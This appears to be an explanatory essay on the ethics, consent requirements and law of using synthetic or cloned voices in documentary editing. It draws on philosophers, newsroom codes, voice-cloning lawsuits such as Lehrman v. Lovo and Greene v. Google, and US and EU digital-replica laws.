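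Rini worries most that people will stop believing genuine recordings, and less that they will believe fakes. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that his enemies had made the tape with Adobe's VoCo. A recording, like a painting, would then be only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made it.

The philosopher Don Fallis makes a related argument in *Seeing is not believing*. He starts from the idea that people need some sources they can trust without much checking, and that video has been one of them. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, which disputes his conclusion, describes how he reasons from Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which a signal carries information to the extent that it changes the probability of what it reports. Suppose a viewer thinks an interviewee is equally likely to have said "fifty" or not, and that a clip of the word would certainly exist if they did. If such a clip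 would exist in only one in a thousand cases where they didn't, hearing it raises the probability that they said it to 99.9 percent. If editors produce such clips in one in ten of those cases, hearing it raises the probability only to 91 percent. The second viewer has less reason to believe any clip, including an honest one, so generating words also harms people who never do it.

Photographers have been able to fake pictures for well over a century, and people still use photographs as evidence. Rini answers this objection by arguing that sound and moving pictures are more compelling than stills, and that someone who doubts a recording can ask for a second one, but software has made it easier to fake both. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, doubts the more pessimistic predictions, arguing that trust in recordings has always depended on social norms as well as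 technology, and that deepfakes are much less alarming once this is clear.

That reply makes a collapse of trust seem less likely, but it does not justify a filmmaker changing an interviewee's words. If norms sustain people's trust in recordings, one of them is presumably that editors don't invent speech, and a filmmaker who breaks that norm is relying on everyone else to follow it.

Rini's argument is limited to recordings of things that happened, chiefly public events. Viewers don't treat a documentary's narration as a record of what the narrator said in the sound booth, and narrators have long re-recorded lines. An interview is different because it documents a conversation.

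### Viewers are owed the facts about how a work was made

Some people think both of these positions give too much weight to what viewers would infer. On the disclosure view, filmmakers owe their audience the facts about how they made a work, even if no one would otherwise believe something false. University of Virginia's *Parts Unknown* describes this as one side of the split over *Roadrunner*, with artistic licence on the other. According to The Daily Beast, Dominic Lees, an AI expert who spoke at a 2025 conference on documentary ethics, can't watch another Neville documentary without thinking, "You deliberately deceived me."

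The case for this view is that filmmakers shouldn't decide for viewers which edits matter. Viewers can't ask about an edit they don't suspect. If filmmakers disclose only what would otherwise mislead, they have to guess what viewers will infer and which errors viewers would mind, and they have an interest in underestimating both the deception and the objections. Neville had consulted Bourdain's friends and says none of them "blinked", but the public's reaction evidently surprised him. A duty to disclose removes the guesswork. It also serves viewers who aren't deceived but want to know for other reasons, such as an objection to synthetic voices replacing actors.

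But a list of production facts could go on indefinitely. Neville said in 2026 that sound mixers who brought out certain frequencies twenty years ago were already using "some version of AI". Even an ordinary cut can contain regenerated speech, so a complete list for a 12-minute film could run to hundreds of entries, and viewers would be unlikely to find the one that mattered. Proponents can answer that the list could go on a page of production notes outside the film, which would take little effort and would let anyone check. That is a reasonable demand, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the filmmaker still has to choose which facts to show viewers as they watch, and that choice depends on what viewers would otherwise believe.

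### What newsroom codes allow

News organizations have had to turn these views into rules, and they agree much more about interviews than about synthetic voices.

PBS, the US public television network, lets producers condense an interview and run a later remark directly after an earlier one if the result fairly represents what the person said. PBS's *Handle Interview Edits with Care* advises them to mark the cut with a flash, a wipe or a different camera angle. Covering the cut with other footage would generally not be transparent enough. Cuts are harder to mark in audio. The Online News Association's ethics guide notes that audio has no equivalent of the ellipsis, so listeners may think the speaker said the sentences in that order. It suggests separating them with commentary or a fade.

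PBS is stricter about edits within a sentence. Producers may not build a sentence from fragments of an interview and present it as a single quotation, even if it sounds like something the speaker might have said. Generally, they should not break apart the subject, verb and object or substitute words from elsewhere. If someone's point needs better wording, a narrator can summarize it. PBS cites a US appeals court on why such edits matter especially in video, where viewers see and hear the person "utter the words". Producers also may not put an answer after a different question or make several interviews look like one.

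Tony Cavin (2025), NPR's standards editor, said in a broadcast interview that an edit must never change the speaker's meaning. NPR is stricter with the president, the vice president and major-party candidates. It makes no internal edits to their speech, not even to remove an "um" or shorten a pause, because their words can move markets and listeners may already know what they said. Cavin warned that even with other people, too much tidying can make a speaker sound more coherent than they were. An older NPR code also bars staff from manipulating audio in a way that misrepresents how or when they obtained it.

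Cavin was speaking because the BBC had just apologized to President Trump for a 2024 documentary that spliced together separate parts of his speech of January 6, 2021. The edit used only real recordings of Trump. The BBC accepted that it was misleading and fell below its standards, but denied defaming him.

The Associated Press set a nearly absolute rule on synthetic speech in 2023. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* states that AP does not alter any elements of its photos, video or audio, and so does not allow generative AI to add or subtract any. Read literally, that rules out even edit A if the noise-removal tool is generative. The BBC's 2025 guidelines are less strict. As quoted in Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, they say that the BBC must not "knowingly and materially mislead audiences" through AI, and that any use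 of AI must be transparent to the audience "in a manner appropriate to the context". The rule against misleading audiences fits the production view but covers only material deception, while the transparency rule fits the disclosure view and allows some discretion in how AI use is disclosed.

The BBC Two documentary *The Jennings vs Alzheimer's* recreated the voice of Carol Jennings, who had lost the ability to speak because of the disease. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* reports the view of one of the BBC's AI leads that this added to the audience's understanding. AP and the BBC do different jobs, which may explain much of the difference between their positions. AP supplies recordings that other outlets use as evidence of events, while television documentaries have always included some staging. Neither position applies directly to an independent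 filmmaker whose film contains both interviews and readings.

### Four questions to ask of an edit

A filmmaker can combine what holds up in the three views into four questions.

1. Who wrote the words?
2. Did this person ever say them aloud, and was it on the occasion shown?
3. What does the format lead viewers to expect?
4. What depends on believing it?

The answers about authorship and speech establish what happened, and the answer about format establishes what viewers will think happened. If these match, the edit doesn't mislead, however much of it is synthetic. If they don't, viewers will believe something false, and the more that depends on that belief, the more the filmmaker has to do about it. NPR's special rule for presidents follows the same logic, since more depends on a president's exact words than on anyone else's.

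PBS suggests that producers check their answers by asking whether viewers would feel deceived if they later saw all the footage. People can feel deceived for poor reasons, and some of the anger about *Roadrunner* was probably discomfort at hearing a dead man. But the check can still help filmmakers notice when they have argued too cleverly. If they would be embarrassed for viewers to see the raw material, one of the four answers is probably wrong.

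| Edit | Who wrote the words | Did this person say them? | What viewers will suppose | What depends on it | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The interviewee | Yes | The interviewee said this | Nothing, unless the noise matters | No |
| B | The filmmaker | Not the new phrase | The narrator stands by the words | The date, which is correct | No |
| C | The interviewee, except one word | Not "fifty" | The interviewee gave this figure | Who vouches for the figure | Yes |
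| D | The dead person | No, only wrote them | The writer recorded the letter | The writer's tone and feelings | Yes, without a notice |
| E | The filmmaker, then a translator | Not in Spanish | This is a dub | Usually very little | Rarely |
| F | The writers quoted | Perhaps never | Somebody is reading quotations | Very little | No, if introduced as readings |

Edit A passes because it keeps the interviewee's words and delivery. It would fail if viewers needed the noise to understand or judge the interview, for example if the interviewee says that the street is quiet at night while lorries go past, or raises their voice over noise that viewers can no longer hear. The Online News Association describes a disagreement about adding noise, in which a producer records a factory manager in a quiet room and mixes in the sound of the factory floor. Some journalists accept this because the manager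 is usually on the floor, while others object that the scene never existed.

In edit B, the filmmaker wrote the new phrase, means it and could have recorded it in a minute. But the edit would mislead viewers if the film presented the narration as a record made at the time, such as a voice diary, because correcting "last May" to "last August" would change what the filmmaker seemed to know then.

Edit D has the same structure as *Roadrunner*'s email line and creates the same false belief, that the writer once read the words aloud. By that measure, some of Neville's three lines were worse than others. A viewer who hears a sentence from a book in Bourdain's voice supposes that he recorded the passage, as he had many others, and the mistake matters little. A viewer who hears the email supposes that Bourdain read a private message into a microphone, in that tone, and may draw conclusions about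 his state of mind. A letter is more like the email than the book. The filmmaker can prevent the false belief by telling viewers at the time that the voice is synthetic, or by hiring an actor who doesn't imitate the writer. An actor also has to choose a tone, but viewers will know that somebody chose it.

Edit E relies on a convention: people who watch a dub expect the words to come from someone other than the original speaker. A cloned voice weakens that convention slightly, since it may suggest that the filmmaker speaks Spanish. In most films nobody would act on that impression, but in a film about interviews in a Spanish-speaking town, viewers might conclude that the filmmaker had talked to people without an interpreter, and so place more trust in the film's account of the conversations.

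When a stock voice reads a written quotation, as in edit F, viewers won't usually mistake it for the writer's own voice. They are more likely to do so if the writer is alive and little known and the voice fits the writer's age and accent. A spoken "she wrote" before the quotation is enough to prevent this.

### The wrong figure in the interview

Edit C is difficult to judge because both versions contain something false. The interviewee gave a wrong figure, and the filmmaker replaced it with the correct one, so viewers now hear the interviewee say something they did not say.

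There is a decent case for correcting the number. Viewers watch the film to learn about its subject, and the edit gives them the right figure. The interviewee may have known it and misspoken, in which case "fifty" is what they meant, and the filmmaker has spared them embarrassment. Radio editors also remove slips of the tongue every day.

But they remove them by cutting, which doesn't supply a new answer. PBS would forbid this edit even if the filmmaker had moved a real "fifty" from elsewhere in the interview, and here no "fifty" was recorded. The interviewee also may not have misspoken. If they believed the number was fifteen, the edit attributes to them a belief they don't hold.

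The false record leads viewers to count the interviewee as a source for the figure, and perhaps as confirmation of what the narrator says elsewhere, when the number comes only from the filmmaker's research. In Rini's terms, the figure is the filmmaker's testimony, and viewers mistake it for a recording of someone else's. They also lose a reason for caution, since a witness who is far off on a central number may be wrong about other things. If the filmmaker's research is wrong, the interviewee will take the blame for the filmmaker's error.

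How serious the problem is depends on the figure being changed. Changing a death toll in an eyewitness's account is serious, while changing the number of chairs in a hall may harm nobody. But such a minor figure hardly needs synthetic speech to correct it, and there are three ordinary ways to deal with it.

Re-recording means asking the interviewee to say the sentence again with the right number. The statement is then true, and the person did say it. The interviewee may also refuse, or explain why they think the number is fifteen, which the filmmaker needs to know before releasing the film. The edit still misrepresents when the person said the sentence, since it comes from a later conversation. PBS has a rule against making several interviews look like one, so the filmmaker should use a visibly different shot or have the narrator mention the second conversation. Re-recording works best for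 a slip of the tongue, when the interviewee is available and glad to fix it.

An on-screen correction leaves "fifteen" in the soundtrack and adds a caption with the right figure and, ideally, its source. It is the only one of the three that keeps the original answer and tells viewers the truth. It can embarrass the interviewee and it interrupts the scene. People listening without watching will miss the caption, so the narrator may need to read out the correction as well. This is the most honest choice when viewers need the sentence and the number matters.

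The filmmaker can cut the wrong figure and have the narrator give the correct one as the filmmaker's own claim. Nobody then appears to say anything they didn't say. Viewers don't learn that the interviewee was wrong, but they no longer rely on the interviewee for the number. The filmmaker has to check that nothing else in the answer depended on the wrong figure. If the interviewee went on to say that such a small number worried nobody, cutting "fifteen" and putting "fifty" in the narration would make them sound callous about a figure they never had in mind.

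A filmmaker who still prefers the synthetic "fifty" could add a caption admitting the change, but a caption would work just as well over the untouched recording.

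## Getting consent from the person whose voice is used

The synthetic "fifty" in edit C also needs the interviewee's permission. The interviewee has presumably signed a release, an agreement permitting the use of their recorded voice or image, but a standard release probably doesn't cover the synthetic word.

### Why an interview release may not be enough

A typical release lets the producer record the interviewee, edit the recording and use it in the film and its publicity, in any medium and without a time limit. Many releases also let the producer alter the material with any current or future technology. A filmmaker could argue that this covers edit C because replacing one word is an alteration, the interviewee signed the form, and courts usually hold adults to the broad terms they accept.

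But a release concerns the recording, which doesn't include the generated word "fifty". People who give interviews expect an editor to choose among their answers, but agreeing to that doesn't clearly mean agreeing to have an answer changed. If the release's wording is unclear, courts often interpret it against whoever wrote it, which is nearly always the producer.

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, limits contract terms that let a producer use a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of someone's voice or likeness, in place of work the person would otherwise have done. Courts generally won't enforce such a term if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating it nor a union contract that deals with replicas. The law applies to agreements for personal or professional services, so it would protect a hired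 narrator but probably not an unpaid interviewee. Its standard is still a sensible one for filmmakers to copy.

### What the interviewee has to agree to

Recording someone and cloning their voice need separate permissions, because a clone can produce new sentences after the interview ends. Even to generate the single word "fifty", Descript requires the interviewee to authorise an AI voice that could also say anything else the filmmaker typed. Other software can make so short an edit without a lasting clone, so the release can prohibit one.

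Consent is safest when the release lists the exact words to be generated. If nobody can know those words in advance, as in a series that will need many small corrections, the release can instead limit what the software may generate, for example to dates, names and figures the interviewee has confirmed. Limiting only the length of the generated speech gives little protection, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

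An editor needs separate permission for each language they dub a person's voice into. Edit E dubs only the filmmaker, but a dub of the whole film could put hundreds of Spanish words in the voice of an interviewee who can't check any of them. The interviewee could ask someone they trust to check the dub, or insist that an actor voice it instead.

If consent has a time limit, the agreement should specify whether it applies to making new edits or to showing the finished film, because a filmmaker can stop making edits on the day of release but can't recall every copy of the film years later. The agreement should also specify whether the synthetic speech may appear in a trailer or another production, and whether the voice service may train its models on the interview.

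The interviewee should hear the whole edited passage before approving it, and watch it if they are on camera. A transcript doesn't show the stress and tone, which the software chooses. If an editor changes "fifteen" to "fifty", for example, the new word might sound indignant when the original was casual.

For edit C, an agreement might read as follows, though a lawyer should adapt it to local law and the deadlines are only examples.

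1. In my interview I said "fifteen". I believe the correct figure is "fifty", and the filmmaker may replace that one word, in English.
2. Software will generate the word in my voice. It may also regenerate up to half a second of my speech on either side and adjust my lips to match.
3. The filmmaker may use the changed passage in this film and its trailer. Any other use, including a dub in my voice, needs a new agreement.
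4. The filmmaker will show me the finished passage and will not publish it until I approve it in writing. Any later change needs my approval again.
5. The film will tell viewers that the word is synthetic.
6. I can refuse, or change my mind before release, and my original interview agreement will stay as it is. The filmmaker may then use my real words or leave them out.
7. If I withdraw after release, the filmmaker will replace the passage within 14 days in every copy they control. They do not have to recover copies that other people hold.
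8. The filmmaker will not keep a clone of my voice or let anyone train AI on my interview. Within 30 days of release they will delete the voice samples and drafts made for this edit, and have the voice service do the same. They may keep the original interview, the finished film and this agreement.

Point 1 is the most useful because an interviewee who still believes the number is fifteen won't sign the consent form. An interviewee who is happy to sign could record the word "fifty" on a phone in less time than it takes to read the form.

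### How voice services check consent

The weakest check is a box that the user ticks to confirm they have the right to clone a voice. Four of the six cloning products that Consumer Reports examined in 2025, those from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required nothing more. A stronger check, which Descript uses, is to have the speaker read a set statement aloud so that the service can compare it with the voice in the sample. Resemble AI required speech recorded live, but the Consumer Reports testers got past that by playing an existing recording.

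Even a perfect check of this sort would show only that the right person agreed to a clone, not which sentences they approved or whether they could still withdraw. The speaker in edit D has died and cannot read a statement aloud, so a service has to take the customer's word or ask for documents. A filmmaker who runs an open model such as VoiceCraft on their own computer faces no check.

Customers of these services also rely on the service to have obtained the permissions it needs. The filmmaker in edit F picks a stock voice from a menu and has no obvious reason to doubt that the speaker consented. The producers of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* were in the same position in 2023, when they used a voice that Lovo offered as "Kyle Snow".

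### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman, a New York voice actor, heard the podcast and recognised the voice as his own. He and another actor, Linnea Sage, sued Lovo in May 2024. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Judge Oetken (2025) sets out their account, which the court had to presume true at that stage. Both actors were hired on the freelance site Fiverr by anonymous buyers, who turned out to be a Lovo employee and, allegedly, one of its founders. When Lehrman asked for a guarantee about how the recordings would be used, his buyer promised "research purposes only". Sage's buyer said the scripts were tests for radio ads and would stay inside the company. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400, then offered subscribers clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers objected, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned".

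In July 2025 Oetken decided which of the claims could go forward.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of their voices, under New York's Civil Rights Law | Survived | The law protects living people's identities, and a clone can be recognisable as a person |
| Consumer deception under New York law | Survived | Lovo allegedly misrepresented the rights it held |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The chat messages set out the price and the limits on use |
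| Copyright, for playing Sage's actual recording to investors | Survived | Lovo had no licence to promote itself with it |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint didn't explain how training works |
| Copyright, for the clones' output | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording doesn't stop someone from making new sounds that imitate it |
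| Federal trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The actors had no protectable mark and showed no false advertising of the kind the law covers |

Lovo's main defence to the Civil Rights Law claim was that a recent New York amendment protects digital replicas of dead people, so living people must fall outside the law. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the court answered that the law covered living people before the amendment. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the consumer claim survived, although a similar federal one failed, because New York's consumer law covers more kinds of misrepresentation.

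For someone drafting a release, the contract ruling matters most. Lovo argued that the agreements were invalid because they were not properly in writing. Oetken held that chat messages could count as a written contract and a screen name as a signature. A filmmaker who reassures an interviewee by text message that the software will "only fix the number" may therefore have set a binding limit. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the case a reminder of the hazards of careless contracts with non-employees.

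### Sound-alikes, from *Midler* to NotebookLM

A person can have a legal claim over an imitation of their voice even when no software copied it. In the 1980s, Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product was wrongful under California's common law, the rules judges develop case by case. It rejected her claim under the state's publicity statute because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

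This is part of the right of publicity, a right mainly under US state law to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice. It is better suited to celebrities and advertisements than to edit C. The *Midler* court observed that media uses with an informative or cultural purpose are generally immune.

David Greene's suit against Google applies *Midler* to AI. Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, says that his voice is imitated by the male voice in NotebookLM, a Google product that turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), filed in Santa Clara County, California, on January 23, he accuses the company of "deliberate acts of theft". Google called the suit "baseless", according to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026). The company says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to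 AllMind's *Popular radio show host David Greene claims Google stole his voice*.

Google moved the case to federal court and argued that only copyright law applied because Greene was really complaining about copies of his recordings. If copyright law had displaced his state claims, he might have had no claim left, since copyright doesn't protect a voice against imitation, as the Lovo ruling shows. Judge Charles Breyer rejected Google's argument and sent the case back to California's courts on July 23, 2026, according to Vondran Legal. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that Breyer looked at the product's output, an imitated voice, rather than the recordings that may have gone into it. He found Greene's claims "just like those in *Midler*, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

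Google then filed a demurrer, arguing that the complaint fails even if everything in it is true. Coats (2026) reported on October 29, in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, that a California judge had overruled the demurrer, so Google must answer the claims. Nobody has yet decided whether the voice imitates Greene. If Google hired an actor, that could help it against the statutory claim, for the same reason Midler lost hers, but would not by itself defeat the common-law claim, since Ford's agency had also hired a professional. The harder question is whether Google wanted a voice like Greene's or got one by chance.

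A filmmaker making edit F can avoid this dispute by not choosing a stock voice for its resemblance to a famous narrator. Other cases may clarify what companies owe the people whose recordings they train on. In August 2026, Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

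### US laws on digital replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers imitations of a voice, which the statute in Midler's case did not. It protects any sound readily identifiable as a particular individual's voice, whether real or simulated. It applies to everyone, famous or not, and also makes people liable for distributing tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas.

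There is still no federal equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or likeness. The Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so state law still decides most of these disputes.

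The bill is still a useful guide to what legislators think consent should contain. The version introduced in May, which the committee later replaced, limited a living adult's licence to ten years and required a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's licence was limited to five years and needed court approval. Finished works could stay in use after a licence expired if they kept to its terms. A release for edit C needs to distinguish in the same way between making new edits and showing the film.

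Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes an exception for portraying real people as themselves in an audiovisual work, and the U.S. Senate bill makes a similar one for documentary or biographical works. Neither exception applies if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. The legal need for consent therefore depends on what viewers believe, so a notice that corrects a false impression can also protect the filmmaker in court.

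Edit C fits these rules badly. The interviewee did take part in the recording, and only one word is false. For existing recordings, the bill covered only changes that materially alter the "fundamental character" of a performance, and it excluded "fleeting or negligible" uses. A filmmaker would have a good argument that either limit excludes a single word, however much it changes the figure.

The interviewee might have a stronger claim under the older law on misquotation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering someone's quoted words can amount to knowing falsehood if it materially changes the meaning, as changing "fifteen" to "fifty" does. But *Masson* was a libel case, so the interviewee would also have to show damage to their reputation, which is difficult if the new figure is right.

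### Voices as personal data in Europe

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, including recordings of their voice. An interviewee doesn't have to be famous or show that anyone exploited their voice commercially to be covered. The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply only when someone uses technical means to identify a person from their voice, for example to unlock a bank account. Editing a word usually doesn't involve this kind of identification, but comparing voices to verify consent may.

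Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and a filmmaker may be able to rely on another. If the filmmaker relies on consent, the person must give it freely and for a specific purpose, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. The person can often demand that their data be deleted afterwards, but EU member states make exceptions for journalism and art, so the result for a documentary varies by country.

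The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The data here include what the interviewee said, so changing "fifteen" to "fifty" makes the recording an inaccurate record of their words, even if fifty is the correct number.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the Copyright Act to let anyone object when realistic digital imitations of their voice or appearance are published without their consent. The protection would continue for 50 years after death. The draft made exceptions for parody and satire, and the planned starting date was March 31, 2026. A filmmaker releasing in Denmark should check the final text.

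### Who can consent for the dead

The writer of the letter in edit D can't consent unless they left instructions that cover a synthetic voice, which few people have done. Without such instructions, the filmmaker has to find out who controls the writer's voice, if anyone does, and who owns the text.

The owner of a dead person's letter, the holder of its copyright and the holder of any rights in the writer's voice may be different people. Whoever received the letter owns the paper, but the copyright in its words normally passes to the writer's heirs and in the EU and the US usually lasts until 70 years after the writer's death. Rights in the voice vary by place. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, though member states can add their own rules. Tennessee protects a voice for ten years after death, and longer if someone keeps using it commercially.

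California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, requires consent to use a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film or sound recording for 70 years after death. The term covers only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, so a private person whose letter is read in a synthetic version of their voice may have no protection. If the person left no instructions and the rights passed by default, the relatives who consent must together hold more than half of them. A surviving spouse shares the rights equally with any children, and can't consent alone if there are any. AB 1836 exempts documentaries unless the filmmaker intends to create the false impression of an authentic recording and succeeds. Telling viewers that the voice reading the letter is synthetic would help the filmmaker qualify for this exemption.

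The best-documented example of an estate's permission is *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, a six-part Netflix series directed by Andrew Rossi and released in 2022. Warhol had dictated his diary by telephone to his friend Pat Hackett, who edited it for publication after his death in 1987. Rossi wanted to hear the diary in Warhol's voice, so Resemble AI built a voice clone from just over three minutes of recordings, and the actor Bill Irwin performed the lines to guide its delivery. The Andy Warhol Foundation, which Warhol's will had created, gave permission, and the series told viewers about the permission near the beginning.

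That was about as clear a mandate as a filmmaker can get from an estate. Warhol chose the body that inherited his rights, and he had spoken most of these thoughts aloud, though not in the exact words Hackett published. Rossi also pointed to Warhol's remark that he wanted to be a machine, but a remark from the 1960s is weak evidence of what he would have wanted done with his voice sixty years later.

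The foundation also couldn't consent on behalf of the other people in Warhol's diary. The series deals at length with his relationship with Jon Gould, a film executive. Warhol wrote in the diary that Gould was angry to learn he was in it and told Warhol not to put anything personal about him there again. Gould had also died by the time the series was made, and viewers now hear about him in a voice that sounds like Warhol's. The letter in edit D may raise the same problem if it discusses its recipient or other relatives. They have no legal say over the writer's voice, but there is good reason to ask them.

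A dead writer's estate can give up its own legal claims, but it can't confirm that the writer would have read the words in the generated tone, and it doesn't necessarily speak for the family. The documentary *Roadrunner* had the estate's approval and still led to a public dispute with Anthony Bourdain's widow. A careful filmmaker would ask the rights holders for a signed licence, then play the finished reading to the people closest to the writer and take a strong objection seriously, even from someone whose signature isn't required.

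### What people can do about an unauthorised voice

Someone who finds an unauthorised clone of their voice will usually start by writing to the publisher and the voice service. The letter should identify the exact passage and ask both to preserve their records, since deleting the clone too early could destroy evidence of how it was made. Removal can be hard to confirm. For example, the voice service Lovo said it had taken down its clones of two actors, but the actors alleged that the voices were still available.

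A court can order a publisher to stop and to pay damages. California's publicity statute entitles a living person to at least $750, even if they can't prove a greater loss, and AB 1836 entitles the holders of a dead person's rights to at least $10,000. The $750 minimum is not much of a threat compared with the cost of a lawsuit. In the EU, a person can also complain to a data protection authority for free.

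For a video on YouTube, a likeness claim is probably quicker. A person or their representative can file one over altered or AI-generated content that matches their face or voice, and the claim can block the video completely. The channel doesn't get a copyright-style strike when a video is blocked, but the two sides can't settle by sharing the revenue, as they often can in copyright claims. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that in August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds for disputing a claim.

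| Ground for dispute | When it applies | How it would work for the documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The creator has documented, verified permission | Edit C, with the signed agreement and written approval |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The use is transformative, as comedy, critique or news | Perhaps edit D, if the letter is newsworthy |
| Content not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited | Not C or D, and doubtful for edit A if an AI tool removed the noise |
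| Claimed content doesn't appear | The person's face or voice isn't in the video | Edit F, if someone thinks the stock voice is theirs |

None of the grounds concerns accuracy or labels, so a filmmaker can't win a dispute by showing that "fifty" is the correct figure, and a caption admitting the edit would not replace the interviewee's permission. The last ground may not help in edit F if the stock voice turns out to be a clone, as Kyle Snow allegedly was. The filmmaker would then need proof from the voice service that the speaker consented, so it is worth asking for it before choosing the voice.

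## Crediting and paying for a synthetic voice

A filmmaker can have every signature the documentary needs and still credit the wrong person. "Narrated by" used to be a simple credit because the person named had spoken the words in their own voice. If someone else wrote the words, the writer had a separate credit. Synthetic speech also separates the voice from the delivery. In edit D, viewers hear one person's voice, but the delivery comes from software or an actor.

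### Writing accurate credits

In D, a "letter read by" credit naming the dead person repeats the false impression that the scene can give. In E, a Spanish credit naming the filmmaker as narrator implies that the filmmaker recorded the narration in Spanish. In F, the name on the voice service's menu may look like a person's, as "Kyle Snow" did in the Lovo case. Edit B doesn't cause this problem because the filmmaker narrated everything except one phrase.

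The simplest solution is to credit each contribution separately.

| Edit | Misleading credit | Accurate credit |
|---|---|---|
| D, guided by an actor | Letter read by [writer] | Letter written by [writer]. Performed by [actor], whose voice software changed to resemble [writer]'s |
| D, generated from text alone | Letter read by [writer] | Letter written by [writer]. Synthetic reading in a clone of [writer]'s voice, with the permission of [rights holder] |
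| E | Spanish narration by [filmmaker] | Spanish translation by [translator]. Synthetic voice cloned from [filmmaker]'s |
| F | Quotations read by [menu name] | Quotations from [writers]. Synthetic voice "[menu name]" from [service] |

When no actor is involved in D, somebody still generates several readings and picks the one that sounds right. That choice sets the tone of the letter, so that person could reasonably be credited with voice direction. If a program translated the narration in E, the credit should name the program and whoever checked its Spanish.

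Some films advertise that they did not use AI, as the 2024 thriller *Heretic* does in its closing credits: "No generative AI was used in the making of this film". VIVE POST-WAVE's *Oscar Contender 'The Brutalist' Sparks Backlash Over AI Usage* (2025) contrasts this with another film from the same company. A documentary maker should be careful about making this claim, because an ordinary noise-removal tool may generate sound and make it untrue.

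### Whose performance was it in *The Brutalist*?

The other film was Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist*, in which Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones play a Hungarian couple and speak some lines in Hungarian. Its editor, Dávid Jancsó, is a native speaker and wanted the pronunciation to convince other Hungarians. According to RedShark News' *Why Oscar contender The Brutalist was shot on VistaVision*, the production first asked the actors to re-record the difficult sounds, then tried using other actors' voices, but neither worked. It then used Respeecher, a Ukrainian company whose software can make one person's speech sound like another's. Brody and Jones recorded their voices for the software, and Jancsó added his own to correct particular sounds.

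The public found out because Jancsó talked about it in that interview in January 2025, when the film was competing for awards. He said the work was "mainly just replacing letters here and there", which an editor could also do by hand, but more slowly. He also said most of the actors' Hungarian dialogue "has a part of me talking in there". TheWrap's *‘The Brutalist’ Editor Admits Film Used AI* gives a much narrower account, in which the software altered only a letter that Brody's character reads aloud for about two minutes. Corbet's statement, which RedShark News added to the interview, confirms that the team refined certain vowels and letters in Hungarian and left the English alone, but it doesn't settle how many lines changed.

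Corbet insisted that the performances were "completely their own". Respeecher (2025) also maintains that Brody's emotional delivery "was never touched". That is a good defence if a performance consists of timing, emphasis and feeling, which came from the actors. But Brody and Jones had worked for months with a dialect coach, and the skill viewers admired in their Hungarian was partly Jancsó's. University of Melbourne's *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?* raises the question of whether actors should be eligible for awards at all when AI has refined their work. Some critics objected more broadly, and Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry* (2025) describes their worry that AI was displacing human craft in the film.

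Film roles have combined two people's voices before. Marni Nixon sang most of Deborah Kerr's songs in *The King and I* (1956) without a screen credit, and Kerr received an Oscar nomination. GZERO Media's *An Oscar for AI-enhanced films* explains that *Emilia Pérez*, another contender in 2025, used Respeecher to blend the lead actress's singing with that of the French singer Camille. A few Hungarian vowels are a small contribution compared with a whole song. A credit such as "additional Hungarian pronunciation by Dávid Jancsó" would have described that contribution fairly and left Brody's credit intact.

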